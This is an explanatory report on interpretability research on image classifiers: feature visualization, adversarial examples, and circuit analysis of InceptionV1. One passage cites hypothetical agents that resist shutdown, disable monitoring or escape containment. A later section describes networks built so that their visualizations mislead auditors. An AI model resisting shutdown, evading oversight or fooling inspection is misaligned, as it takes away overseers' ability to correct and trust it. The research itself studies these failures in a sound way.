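# Image classifiers in AI safety research from 2015 to 2020, and what carried over to language models

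## Image classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents and the claim in question

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a score for each of a fixed list of labels, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Between 2015 and 2020, much research on the safety of advanced AI dealt with agents that learn by trial and error, but some safety researchers worked on image classifiers instead. They tried to work out what these networks had learned, and to stop them failing on unusual inputs or inputs designed to fool them. Researchers later pursued both goals with language models.

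Theorists of AI risk have often pictured advanced AI as an agent that chooses actions to maximize a utility function, a fixed measure of how good the outcomes are. Critics have repeatedly argued that this picture determined what safety researchers paid attention to. The work on image classifiers is a natural place to test that criticism, because a network that only labels photographs fits the picture badly.

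### From pixels to a label

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which became the classifier that later interpretability researchers studied most closely. The classifier won the 2014 round of an annual image-recognition contest. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so the input consists of 150,528 numbers.

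The first layer slides small filters across the image. A filter is a block of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels deep in three colours, or 147 weights in all. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₄₇x₁₄₇ + b)

The result, a, is the filter's activation at that spot. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a high activation where a bright region meets a dark one, so it works as a crude edge detector. Sliding the same filter over the whole image is called convolution. InceptionV1's first layer moves 64 filters two pixels at a time, which gives a 112-by-112 grid of positions with 64 activations at each.

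The next layer applies its own filters to that grid, treating it like an image with 64 colour channels, and each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. By the last convolutional stage, the grid measures 7 by 7, with 1,024 activations at each position. Each activation there depends on a large part of the image and on combinations of combinations of edges. Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules", each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. The network has 22 layers, counting only those with weights, and about 6.8 million weights, roughly a twelfth as many as the contest's 2012 winner.

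Researchers call one element of a layer a neuron, a unit or a channel. Strictly, a channel is one filter's output over the whole grid, and a neuron is that output at a single position. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on what InceptionV1's layers respond to, draws this distinction but mostly uses "neuron" for the whole channel, as does much of the later literature.

At the top, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over the grid and computes 1,000 weighted sums of the averages, one for each label. These sums are the class scores, or logits. A last formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If S_c is the score of class c, then

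P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), summing over all classes k.

With three labels scored 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

The classifier's weights come from training on labelled photographs, here from ImageNet, rather than from an engineer's choices. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives ImageNet's size as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The contest used 1,000 of those categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The dataset's builders gathered pictures from search engines and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.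 Dog breeds make up 120 of the 1,000 categories.

Training starts from weights that label images no better than chance. The training program feeds in an image and computes a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, then calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the loss. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process over the whole training set many times. Szegedy and colleagues estimated that a few high-end graphics processors could finish training within a week. A single copy of the network, given one crop of each validation image, left the correct label out of its top five guesses 10.07% of the time. The winning entry averaged seven copies over 144 crops per image, which reduced the error to 6.67%.

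The labels constrain only the final output. The features that the thousands of neurons in between respond to are a by-product of training, and the error rate does not reveal them.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Every step from pixels to scores is differentiable, so backpropagation can also run all the way back to the image. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the "Siberian husky" score with respect to the input shows how much the score would change if each of the 150,528 input numbers rose slightly. One backward pass computes the whole gradient.

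Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the idea for classifiers of this kind. Near a given image I₀, the class score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values,

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

If the entry of w for some pixel's red value is 0.3, raising that value by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.03. The score is most sensitive to the pixels with large entries, positive or negative. Simonyan and colleagues drew the entries as a map and used it to guess where the object was in the picture. In the 2013 contest for locating objects, their guesses had a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network whose training data didn't include objects' positions, and it is some evidence that the gradient carries information about the picture's content.

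The approximation holds only close to I₀, so going further requires repeated small steps along the gradient, which is recomputed at each new image. Feature visualization uses this procedure to raise a chosen score or activation, starting from a blank or random image. The resulting image shows what that part of the network responds to. Simonyan and colleagues used this method to search for the image that maximizes S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. They maximized the raw score rather than the softmax probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other labels fall.

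An attacker can use the same derivative to make a tiny change to an ordinary photograph. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports changing GoogLeNet's label with one step too small to see. The result is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong.

### Agents, reward and utility

Reinforcement learning trains a different kind of system, called an agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, describes the standard set-up. At each time step the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or a movement of a robot arm, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. A policy maps the history of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action. The environment or the user also supplies a reward at each step,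 which is a single number. The agent's objective is to maximize either average reward or a total in which later rewards count for less.

Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement-learning agent works in a loop, where its actions affect its later inputs. In a video game, a joystick movement changes what appears on the screen next, but it may affect the reward only hundreds of steps later, so the training algorithm has to determine which of many earlier actions deserves the credit. A classifier gives one answer per image, which has no influence on which image comes next, and the correct label is available immediately during training.

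An agent that maximizes reward resembles the ideal decision maker of economics, and the resemblance has a mathematical basis. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences between gambles over possible histories satisfy four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. Completeness requires the person to prefer one gamble or be indifferent for every pair. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Independence requires, for example, that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture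 of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* how expected utility relates to reward. The reward for a step can be defined as the change in utility that the step brings. If the utility of the history so far runs 0, 2, 5, 4, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, and they sum to the final utility, 4. But such a reward may depend on the entire past, whereas reinforcement learning normally computes it from the latest experience. Bowling and colleagues showed that rewards can be computed that way only if preferences satisfy a fifth axiom, which sets the factor by which the difference in utility between two futures shrinks when the same step comes before both. If preferences satisfy all five axioms, maximizing reward is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

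The completeness axiom rules out goals under which two outcomes are incomparable, as some philosophers take justice and mercy to be. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot express such goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that a rational agent need not obey expected utility theory at all. "Utility maximizer" describes the reinforcement-learning objective quite exactly, but the behaviour that training produces can differ from the objective an engineer writes down, so whether the term describes a particular trained agent is an empirical question.

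Training a classifier also means optimizing a number, and with enough ingenuity one can write down a utility function that any object maximizes, a rock included. So why does a classifier not look like a maximizer too? Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a useful test: would the system behave differently if its actions had different effects? Suppose a farmer connects a classifier to a henhouse door, so that the label "fox" shuts it, and then rewires the door so that "fox" opens it. The classifier goes on answering "fox". This alone does not separate the two kinds of system, because a game-playing policy that has finished training is usually just as rigid, and Kenton and colleagues accept that by their definition it is generally not an agent. They apply the term to the training process together with its product. Retrain the game player in a world where the buttons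 do something else, and a different policy comes out. Retrain the classifier on the same labelled photographs, and the door still makes no difference, because nothing that happens after the label enters the cost. (New labels would produce a new classifier, so a determined theorist could still call its training an agent, in a world one answer long.)

Several classic worries about advanced AI depend on those later consequences. Leike and colleagues list an agent with an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, one that disables its monitoring when unsupervised, and one that breaks out of containment. Each agent has a reason to act this way only if the act affects its future reward, and a network that labels photographs has no future reward.

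### Two versions of the claim

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) wrote that studies of superintelligent systems had typically assumed "a mind in a rational utility-directed agent", an abstraction first developed as an idealized model of human decision makers. Drexler was arguing for a different picture and so had a motive to stress how common this one was. The remark also concerns writing about superintelligence, and how much that writing influenced the daily work of people who ran experiments on neural networks is in dispute.

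The strong version of the claim is that the utility-maximizer framing alone determined which problems safety researchers worked on. The weak version is that the framing was the main influence among several.

To avoid assuming the answer, this report counts people as safety researchers if they gave reducing harm from advanced AI as a reason for their work, or if their funder paid for it for that reason. Many people who studied classifiers do not meet this definition. Szegedy and colleagues wanted accuracy with a reasonable amount of computation, and Simonyan and colleagues wanted to know what aspects of visual appearance a network captures. Neither paper gives safety as a reason. Safety researchers later used these results, but the papers are not evidence of what safety researchers focused on.

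A single well-documented case in which safety researchers put real effort into classifiers, for reasons that did not come from the utility-maximizer picture, could refute the strong version. The reasons are harder to check than the effort, because an agent that acts on camera images needs some way of processing them, and someone who fears a future maximizer might study a classifier as a convenient stand-in. The agenda by Leike and colleagues is about agents throughout, yet it lists interpretability as one of five ways to build trust in them and acknowledges adversarial inputs as a relevant weakness of machine learning. A classifier paper written in the service of that agenda would be compatible with even the strong version. Researchers' explanations at the time for choosing classifiers are therefore stronger evidence than the choice itself or their recollections years later.

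One good counterexample does little against the weak version, since a main influence can have exceptions. The evidence would have to show what proportion of safety researchers worked on problems they justified without appealing to maximizers, what share of the money went to that work, and whether the agendas that newcomers read treated such problems as central or marginal. These measures can give different results. A field's arguments may be mostly about utility maximizers while its experimenters work on something else, and "attention" could refer to either the arguments or the experiments.

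## Feature visualization: making images that show what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization uses the input gradient to change an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. If the resulting image is full of fur, the neuron probably responds to fur. Engineers at Google made the method famous in 2015 with dreamlike pictures of birds and pagodas. By 2020, researchers at the University of Tübingen were testing whether such pictures help people predict what a network does.

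### Climbing the gradient

Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen neuron on an image x, with the network's weights held fixed. The goal is the image x* that makes f(x) as large as possible. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the search as one repeated update:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size, which sets how far the pixels move in each round.

Take a unit that sees four pixels in a row, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with weights (1, 1, −1, −1):

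f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Start from greyish noise, (0.52, 0.47, 0.49, 0.48), which gives an activation of 0.02. Because the total is positive, the gradient equals the weights. One step with η = 0.1 gives (0.62, 0.57, 0.39, 0.38) and an activation of 0.42. After six steps, with pixel values cut off at 0 and 1, the image is (1, 1, 0, 0). Two white pixels now sit beside two black ones, which is an edge, and the activation has reached its maximum of 2. (Had the noise summed to less than zero, the gradient would have been zero too, and the search would have needed a different start.)

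For a neuron deep in a network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the climb may end on a local peak rather than the highest one. Researchers also subtract a penalty R(x) for images they consider unrealistic, such as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on extreme pixel values. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the objective as

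x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ],

where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The target f can be a single neuron at a single position, a whole channel, a class score, a weighted combination of neurons, or an entire layer. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximize a whole channel, so a pattern counts wherever it appears in the image. *Feature Visualization* also adds a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, which produces a black-and-white mosaic. To enhance an entire layer, the program maximizes the sum of the squares of its activations. Squaring gives the most weight to neurons that are already active, so whatever the layer has faintly detected in the starting image grows stronger.

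### Why plain ascent produces noise

On a real classifier, the procedure on its own fills the image with high-frequency noise, meaning patterns in which brightness jumps from one pixel to the next. These patterns activate the neuron strongly but don't look like anything recognizable. They seem closely related to adversarial examples.

Nobody has fully explained the noise, but *Feature Visualization* traces part of it to the way classifiers shrink an image. InceptionV1's first filters are seven pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so away from the borders, some pixels fall under 9 filter positions and others under 12 or 16. Pixels covered by more positions tend to get larger gradients. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven, because it passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. These effects create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which every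 step of gradient ascent adds to the image.

Most papers on the subject propose a new remedy. A frequency penalty lowers an image's score for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image slightly at each step. This also suppresses real edges, because they are differences between neighbouring pixels too. Suppose a four-pixel edge detector has an activation of 2 on the sharp edge (1, 1, 0, 0) and 4/3 on the smooth ramp (1, ⅔, ⅓, 0). If the penalty is λR(x), where R(x) is the sum of squared differences between neighbours and λ is 2, the edge scores 2 − 2 = 0 and the ramp scores 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3. The ramp now scores higher, so the optimized image shows a blur instead of the edge that the unit detects. A filter that smooths flat areas but preserves edges reduces this problem somewhat.

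The program can also move, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. These random changes also weaken the response. Fel and colleagues tried the 2017 method on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Without the random changes, the class score that the images reached rose from 3.2 to 12.4, but the images looked less like real photographs.

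A learned prior gives the most realistic pictures. The researcher takes a second network, a generator that produces lifelike images, and optimizes its input instead of the pixels. This makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the classifier and which from the generator. If the generator can produce only whole dogs, the picture for a neuron that responds to fur will show a whole dog.

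The Fourier parameterization relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine grain. The optimizer adjusts the waves rather than the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

Here z lists the strength and position of each wave, w multiplies broad waves by larger factors than fine ones, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. A step of a given size in z therefore changes the coarse structure a lot and the fine detail very little. Every image is still possible and the local maxima are the same, but the optimization may reach a different one. *Feature Visualization* reports much better pictures from this change, especially when combined with random shifts, but leaves open whether it does more than speed up the search.

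Fel and colleagues found that on newer networks, the fine grain came back however many random transformations they applied. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave that makes up the image at its average in real photographs and optimizes only the waves' positions. They acknowledge that an informative picture of a feature may need a mix of waves that photographs lack, which this method would rule out.

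### Several images for one neuron

Even a clean image can be misleading, because it shows only one of the things that activate the neuron. For one channel of InceptionV1, simple optimization produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

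To get different images, the program optimizes several at once and rewards them for being unlike each other. For each image a, it computes a table G_a, called a Gram matrix. The entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations, summed over all positions, so the table records which channels are active together but not where. The program then adds this diversity term to the objective:

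C = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summing over all pairs of different images

The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Pushing the images to differ can make unrelated details appear, such as stray eyes, or create unnatural differences between the images.

For another channel, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and car bodies, which no single idea covers. *Feature Visualization* presented such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. Researchers later called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

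### From DeepDream to Activation Atlases

The basic idea dates from 2009, but it reached the public in June 2015. In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and optimized the image for labels such as "banana". This worked only when they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in photographs. They also started from ordinary pictures and enhanced whatever a chosen layer detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each pass made it more bird-like, until a detailed bird appeared. Google released the code as DeepDream, which "grew into a small art movement", as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recalled in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a blog post announcing a research article of the same name.

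The post also describes the later research as a continuation of DeepDream. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert applied the technique to single neurons instead of whole layers and published a picture for every channel of InceptionV1.

For any position in a photograph, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) lists the most active neurons and shows each one's feature visualization, so the reader sees a picture of a floppy ear instead of "channel 400". It then estimates how much each neuron contributed to a label by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the label's score rises with that activation. A floppy-ear neuron with an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.5 would contribute about 1 to the score for "Labrador retriever". Because hundreds of channels are too many to look at, the article also merges channels that are active together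 into a few groups. These groups have to be recomputed for every photograph.

In 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* extended the approach from one photograph to a large sample of images. An activation atlas is a map on which similar patterns of activation lie close together, with a visualization drawn for each region. It gives an overview of what InceptionV1 can represent, but it covers only activations that occur in the sampled images.

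*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens with three reasons for explaining a network's decisions: to be confident about how it behaves in the real world, to detect bias, and to satisfy scientific curiosity. None of them involves an agent pursuing a goal or mentions harm from advanced AI.

### Whether the images help people predict activations

For years, the evidence that feature visualization worked was mostly that the pictures looked meaningful. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the method with human participants. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that weakly activated it, then picked which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images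 made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, almost four seconds faster. Without references they did little better than chance, so the synthetic images did convey some information. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With a single reference image, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones.

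One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that such explanations are meant to show how a network processes natural images. They also noted that choosing test photographs from the two extremes of activation had made the task easy.

*Feature Visualization* had already given a better reply in defense of synthetic images in 2017. It argued that optimization isolates what causes an activation, while photographs also include whatever tends to appear alongside the cause. Suppose the four-pixel unit has a fifth pixel with weight zero, which happens to be bright in the training photographs whenever the first two are. Every strongly activating photograph will then show a bright fifth pixel, and a viewer will conclude that it matters. Gradient ascent leaves that pixel at its random starting value, because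 its gradient is zero.

The optimizer produces whatever raises the activation, which may include more than the object named by the label. When Mordvintsev and colleagues used one network to generate images of dumbbells, every image included a muscular arm attached to the dumbbell. They suspected that the network's training images never showed a dumbbell without an arm. The arm apparently raised the dumbbell score, which is useful to know about a classifier.

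If synthetic images show what causes a channel to activate, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 online workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, with a square patch hiding a different area in each copy. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants chose which copy activated the channel more.

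Participants were right about 68% of the time with synthetic references and 60% with no references. Photographs, partly blurred photographs, and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images all gave 66% or 67%. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63%. The advantage that synthetic images have in principle therefore did not show up in people's predictions. However, the patches were large and of one fixed size, and synthetic images might do better in a test that could separate an eye from the face around it.

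These studies covered only InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the original task on nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images considerably more helpful, though still less helpful than photographs.

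The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic references and also dropped sharply with reference photographs, so people can learn rather little about a neuron's ordinary behaviour from extreme examples of either kind.

The Tübingen studies share several authors, so a result from another group is valuable. Fel and colleagues, based mainly at Brown University and in Toulouse, gave 174 people a similar task with covered images, but for the output units of three networks. They found no significant difference between showing people visualizations made with the 2017 method and showing them none, though their own MACO images did help.

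*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaced the objective of maximizing an activation. Its program looks for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images that excite the neuron. In a test with 42 people on nine inner neurons, participants were right 95% of the time with these images, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. Neither study compared its images with plain photographs, so we don't know whether the improved methods would beat Borowski and colleagues' baseline. VITAL also brings back some of the problem that optimization was meant to solve, since matching real images can add features that only appear alongside whatever excites the neuron. Görgün and colleagues try to limit this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the target neuron.

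### Networks altered to mislead

Optimized images often produce activations well beyond the range that photographs produce. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. The model predicted that a face-selective brain area would respond about four times as strongly to the optimized image as to a photograph of a face. A neuron's behaviour at such extremes may have little to do with its behaviour on ordinary images.

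Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this gap to build networks whose visualizations are false. Suppose F is the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to donuts. The researchers trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualization. It was right 99.5% of the time. They then wired up a new unit, A, which in simplified form works like this:

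B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

A unit can be altered so that it responds to feathers in photographs but its visualization shows a donut. When the input is a photograph, a very large weight k suppresses the donut signal, leaving only the feather signal. During visualization, the feather signal is suppressed instead, so the gradient leads to a picture of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues altered every output unit of InceptionV1 in this way, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant could make the units display the *Mona Lisa*. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same visualization without changing its accuracy.

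Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so the demonstration mainly concerns auditors who inspect a model that someone else trained. The researchers' test of an unaltered InceptionV1 matters more for everyday use. They compared the activations produced by a class's visualization with those produced by photographs of that class. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, these activations were hardly more alike than those for photographs of unrelated classes. Some of the difference might arise because an image that isolates the cause of a score should leave out backgrounds that photographs of one class share, such as grass and sky, but it is hard to believe that this explains nearly all of the difference over so many layers.

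Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a function's highest and lowest points are not enough to predict its other values unless one already knows a great deal about the function. For example, if the four-pixel unit's weights are changed to (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5), the best image is still (1, 1, 0, 0), the highest activation is still 2 and the lowest is still 0. Visualizing the maximum therefore can't distinguish the two units, even though the original gives 0 on the image (1, 0, 0, 1) and the new one gives 1.

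They advised using feature visualization to explore a network and form hypotheses, confirming those hypotheses by other means, and always looking at real examples as well. For the two four-pixel units, confirmation is simple because their weights clearly show the difference.

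## Circuits: reading a computation from the weights

The weights of a unit with four inputs determine what it computes. In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to explain the neurons of image classifiers by their weights in the same way, and a team at the AI company OpenAI extended the work to larger circuits in InceptionV1. The online journal *Distill* published their work in 2020 and 2021 as a series of articles called the Circuits thread. The article *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. The weights determine everything the network does, but a weight of 0.8 from channel 12 to channel 37 is informative only to someone who knows that channel 12 responds to wheels and channel 37 to cars.

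Researchers therefore must work out what the neurons in two neighbouring layers respond to before they can interpret the weights between them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah explained that the team often used feature visualizations as names for neurons.

The connection between two channels in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. A positive weight in the top left corner makes the later neuron more active when the earlier feature appears above and to the left. InceptionV1 splits many of these connections into two steps, with a narrow layer in between. The team multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the cut-off at zero between them, so the grids they read slightly simplify the real network.

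### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series with three claims. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A direction can be a single neuron or a combination such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. The third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even ones that learn different tasks.

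Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

The claim about features had the strongest support, from thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons and a detailed case for a few families of them. The claim about circuits had several worked examples, all from one network. The evidence for universality was that the team had seen two kinds of early-layer feature recur in several networks, which they described as anecdotal. Even the claim about features was controversial. Other researchers had argued that classifiers respond mainly to texture, or that the neurons people can interpret matter less than the ones they can't.

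### The case for curve detectors

The team examined curve detectors most closely. These fall between edge detectors, which most researchers already agreed networks contain, and detectors for ears or faces, whose existence many doubted. In the second of InceptionV1's nine Inception modules, ten neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

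*Zoom In* offers seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what activates the neurons. Feature visualization reliably produces curves. The ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, while moderately activating photographs tend to contain flatter or slightly rotated ones. The researchers also drew artificial curves, varying the orientation, curvature and background. The neurons again responded to curves near the expected orientation, but did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

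Strong activations are rare, so the team also looked at ordinary ones. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated a particular curve neuron. Curves reliably caused the strongest activations. But the neuron was active for about 11% of the patches, usually weakly, and curves and imperfect curves together accounted for only about 55% of its total activation. The team attributed the rest to noise and to labelling errors, since Cammarata had missed faint curves in some patches. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a faint curve. Olah and colleagues accepted that their evidence could not rule out that the neurons also respond to something else that is rare.

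The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights. A curve detector gets most of its input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The 5-by-5 grid of weights from a simpler curve detector to a full one of the same orientation contains a curved band of positive weights, surrounded by slightly negative or zero weights. The full detector therefore responds to smaller curves that touch the larger curve at any point along it and point the same way there, which *Zoom In* calls tangent curves. The weights from simpler detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same band.

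To see why this arrangement works, suppose the band has five positions, each with an invented weight of 0.5 from the matching detector and −0.5 from the opposite one. A good curve activates the matching detector at 1 in all five positions and leaves the other at 0, so the full detector receives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. A straight line might activate both simpler detectors weakly, at 0.4, so the full detector receives 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0 and stays inactive.

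The band of positive weights rotates with the orientation of the detector, a pattern the team called equivariance, so someone who understands one of the ten neurons largely understands the other nine. Later layers use these neurons to detect features such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which also fits the interpretation.

In the last test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built replacement curve detectors without any training. *Curve Circuits* describes how they set the weights by hand, following their account of how the original detectors work. A small Python program filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The researchers then showed drawn curves to both sets of detectors. Across a range of radii and orientations, the activations of the hand-set neurons approximated those of the trained ones.

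This is much harder to achieve than a plausible interpretation of a picture, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced neurons that respond to something else. But drawn curves are the easiest case. The hand-written detectors lacked the originals' tolerance for different colours and textures, so the researchers captured the core of the algorithm but left out some of what makes it work on photographs.

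### Blurred backgrounds and dog heads

People might guess that a vision network contains curve detectors, so finding them raises the worry that researchers find only the features they expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of fifteen neurons in InceptionV1's first Inception module that the team had not expected. These neurons respond when one side of their field of view has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Examples include a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

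To find out how the network computes this, the researchers looked at the strongest weights coming into these neurons. The same two groups of earlier neurons appeared every time, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. A standard technique for splitting a table of numbers into a few simple components, non-negative matrix factorization, also recovered the two groups. When the researchers tested the groups on artificial patterns, each responded to its own range of detail and mostly ignored the pattern's orientation. The detectors get their orientation from how the weights place the two groups in space. For a detector that prefers detail on the left, the computation is roughly

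a = max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left),

where H and L are the activations of the fine-texture and coarse-texture groups. Feathers on the left and blur on the right give H_left = 1 and L_right = 1, so a = 2. Feathers on both sides give H_left = H_right = 1, and a = 0.

Photographers often keep the subject in focus and the background blurred, so a sudden change in the amount of detail is a useful clue to an object's edge. In the next layer, eight of the twenty neurons most strongly connected to these detectors use this clue to help detect boundaries. They respond in much the same way whichever side has the detail, because the object can be on either side of the edge.

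Dog heads require a longer circuit, which spans four layers. InceptionV1 has one set of neurons for dog heads facing left and a mirror-image set for heads facing right. Over three layers, each set has negative weights to the other, so evidence for one direction counts against the opposite one. Later neurons then respond to either direction. In simplified form, if l and r are the evidence for the two directions, then

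head = max(0, l − r) + max(0, r − l).

A clear left-facing head with l = 3 and r = 0 gives 3, while a jumble of eyes, snouts and fur that supports both directions equally, with l = r = 3, gives 0. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this circuit, because a network could detect dogs more crudely by checking for the right parts in any arrangement. InceptionV1 partly does that too, through more direct connections that bypass the two pathways. The positions of the weights also match the animal's anatomy, so a neuron for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the side where it should be.

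The researchers checked part of this circuit by editing it. Olah reported that when they removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. An account of a circuit predicts what should happen when someone changes particular weights, so an experiment can show that the account is wrong. *Zoom In* used this point to argue that interpretability could become an empirical science like biology, even without an agreed benchmark for good explanations.

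### A car stored in dog neurons

A neuron further up the network detects cars, using weights that make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Unexpectedly, the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs, rather than keeping or refining it in a dedicated car neuron.

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One channel's visualizations, for example, showed both cats and car bodies. In the car circuit, the network separates cars from dogs and then mixes them again in the next layer, so the mixture can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that the network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to store more features than it has neurons.

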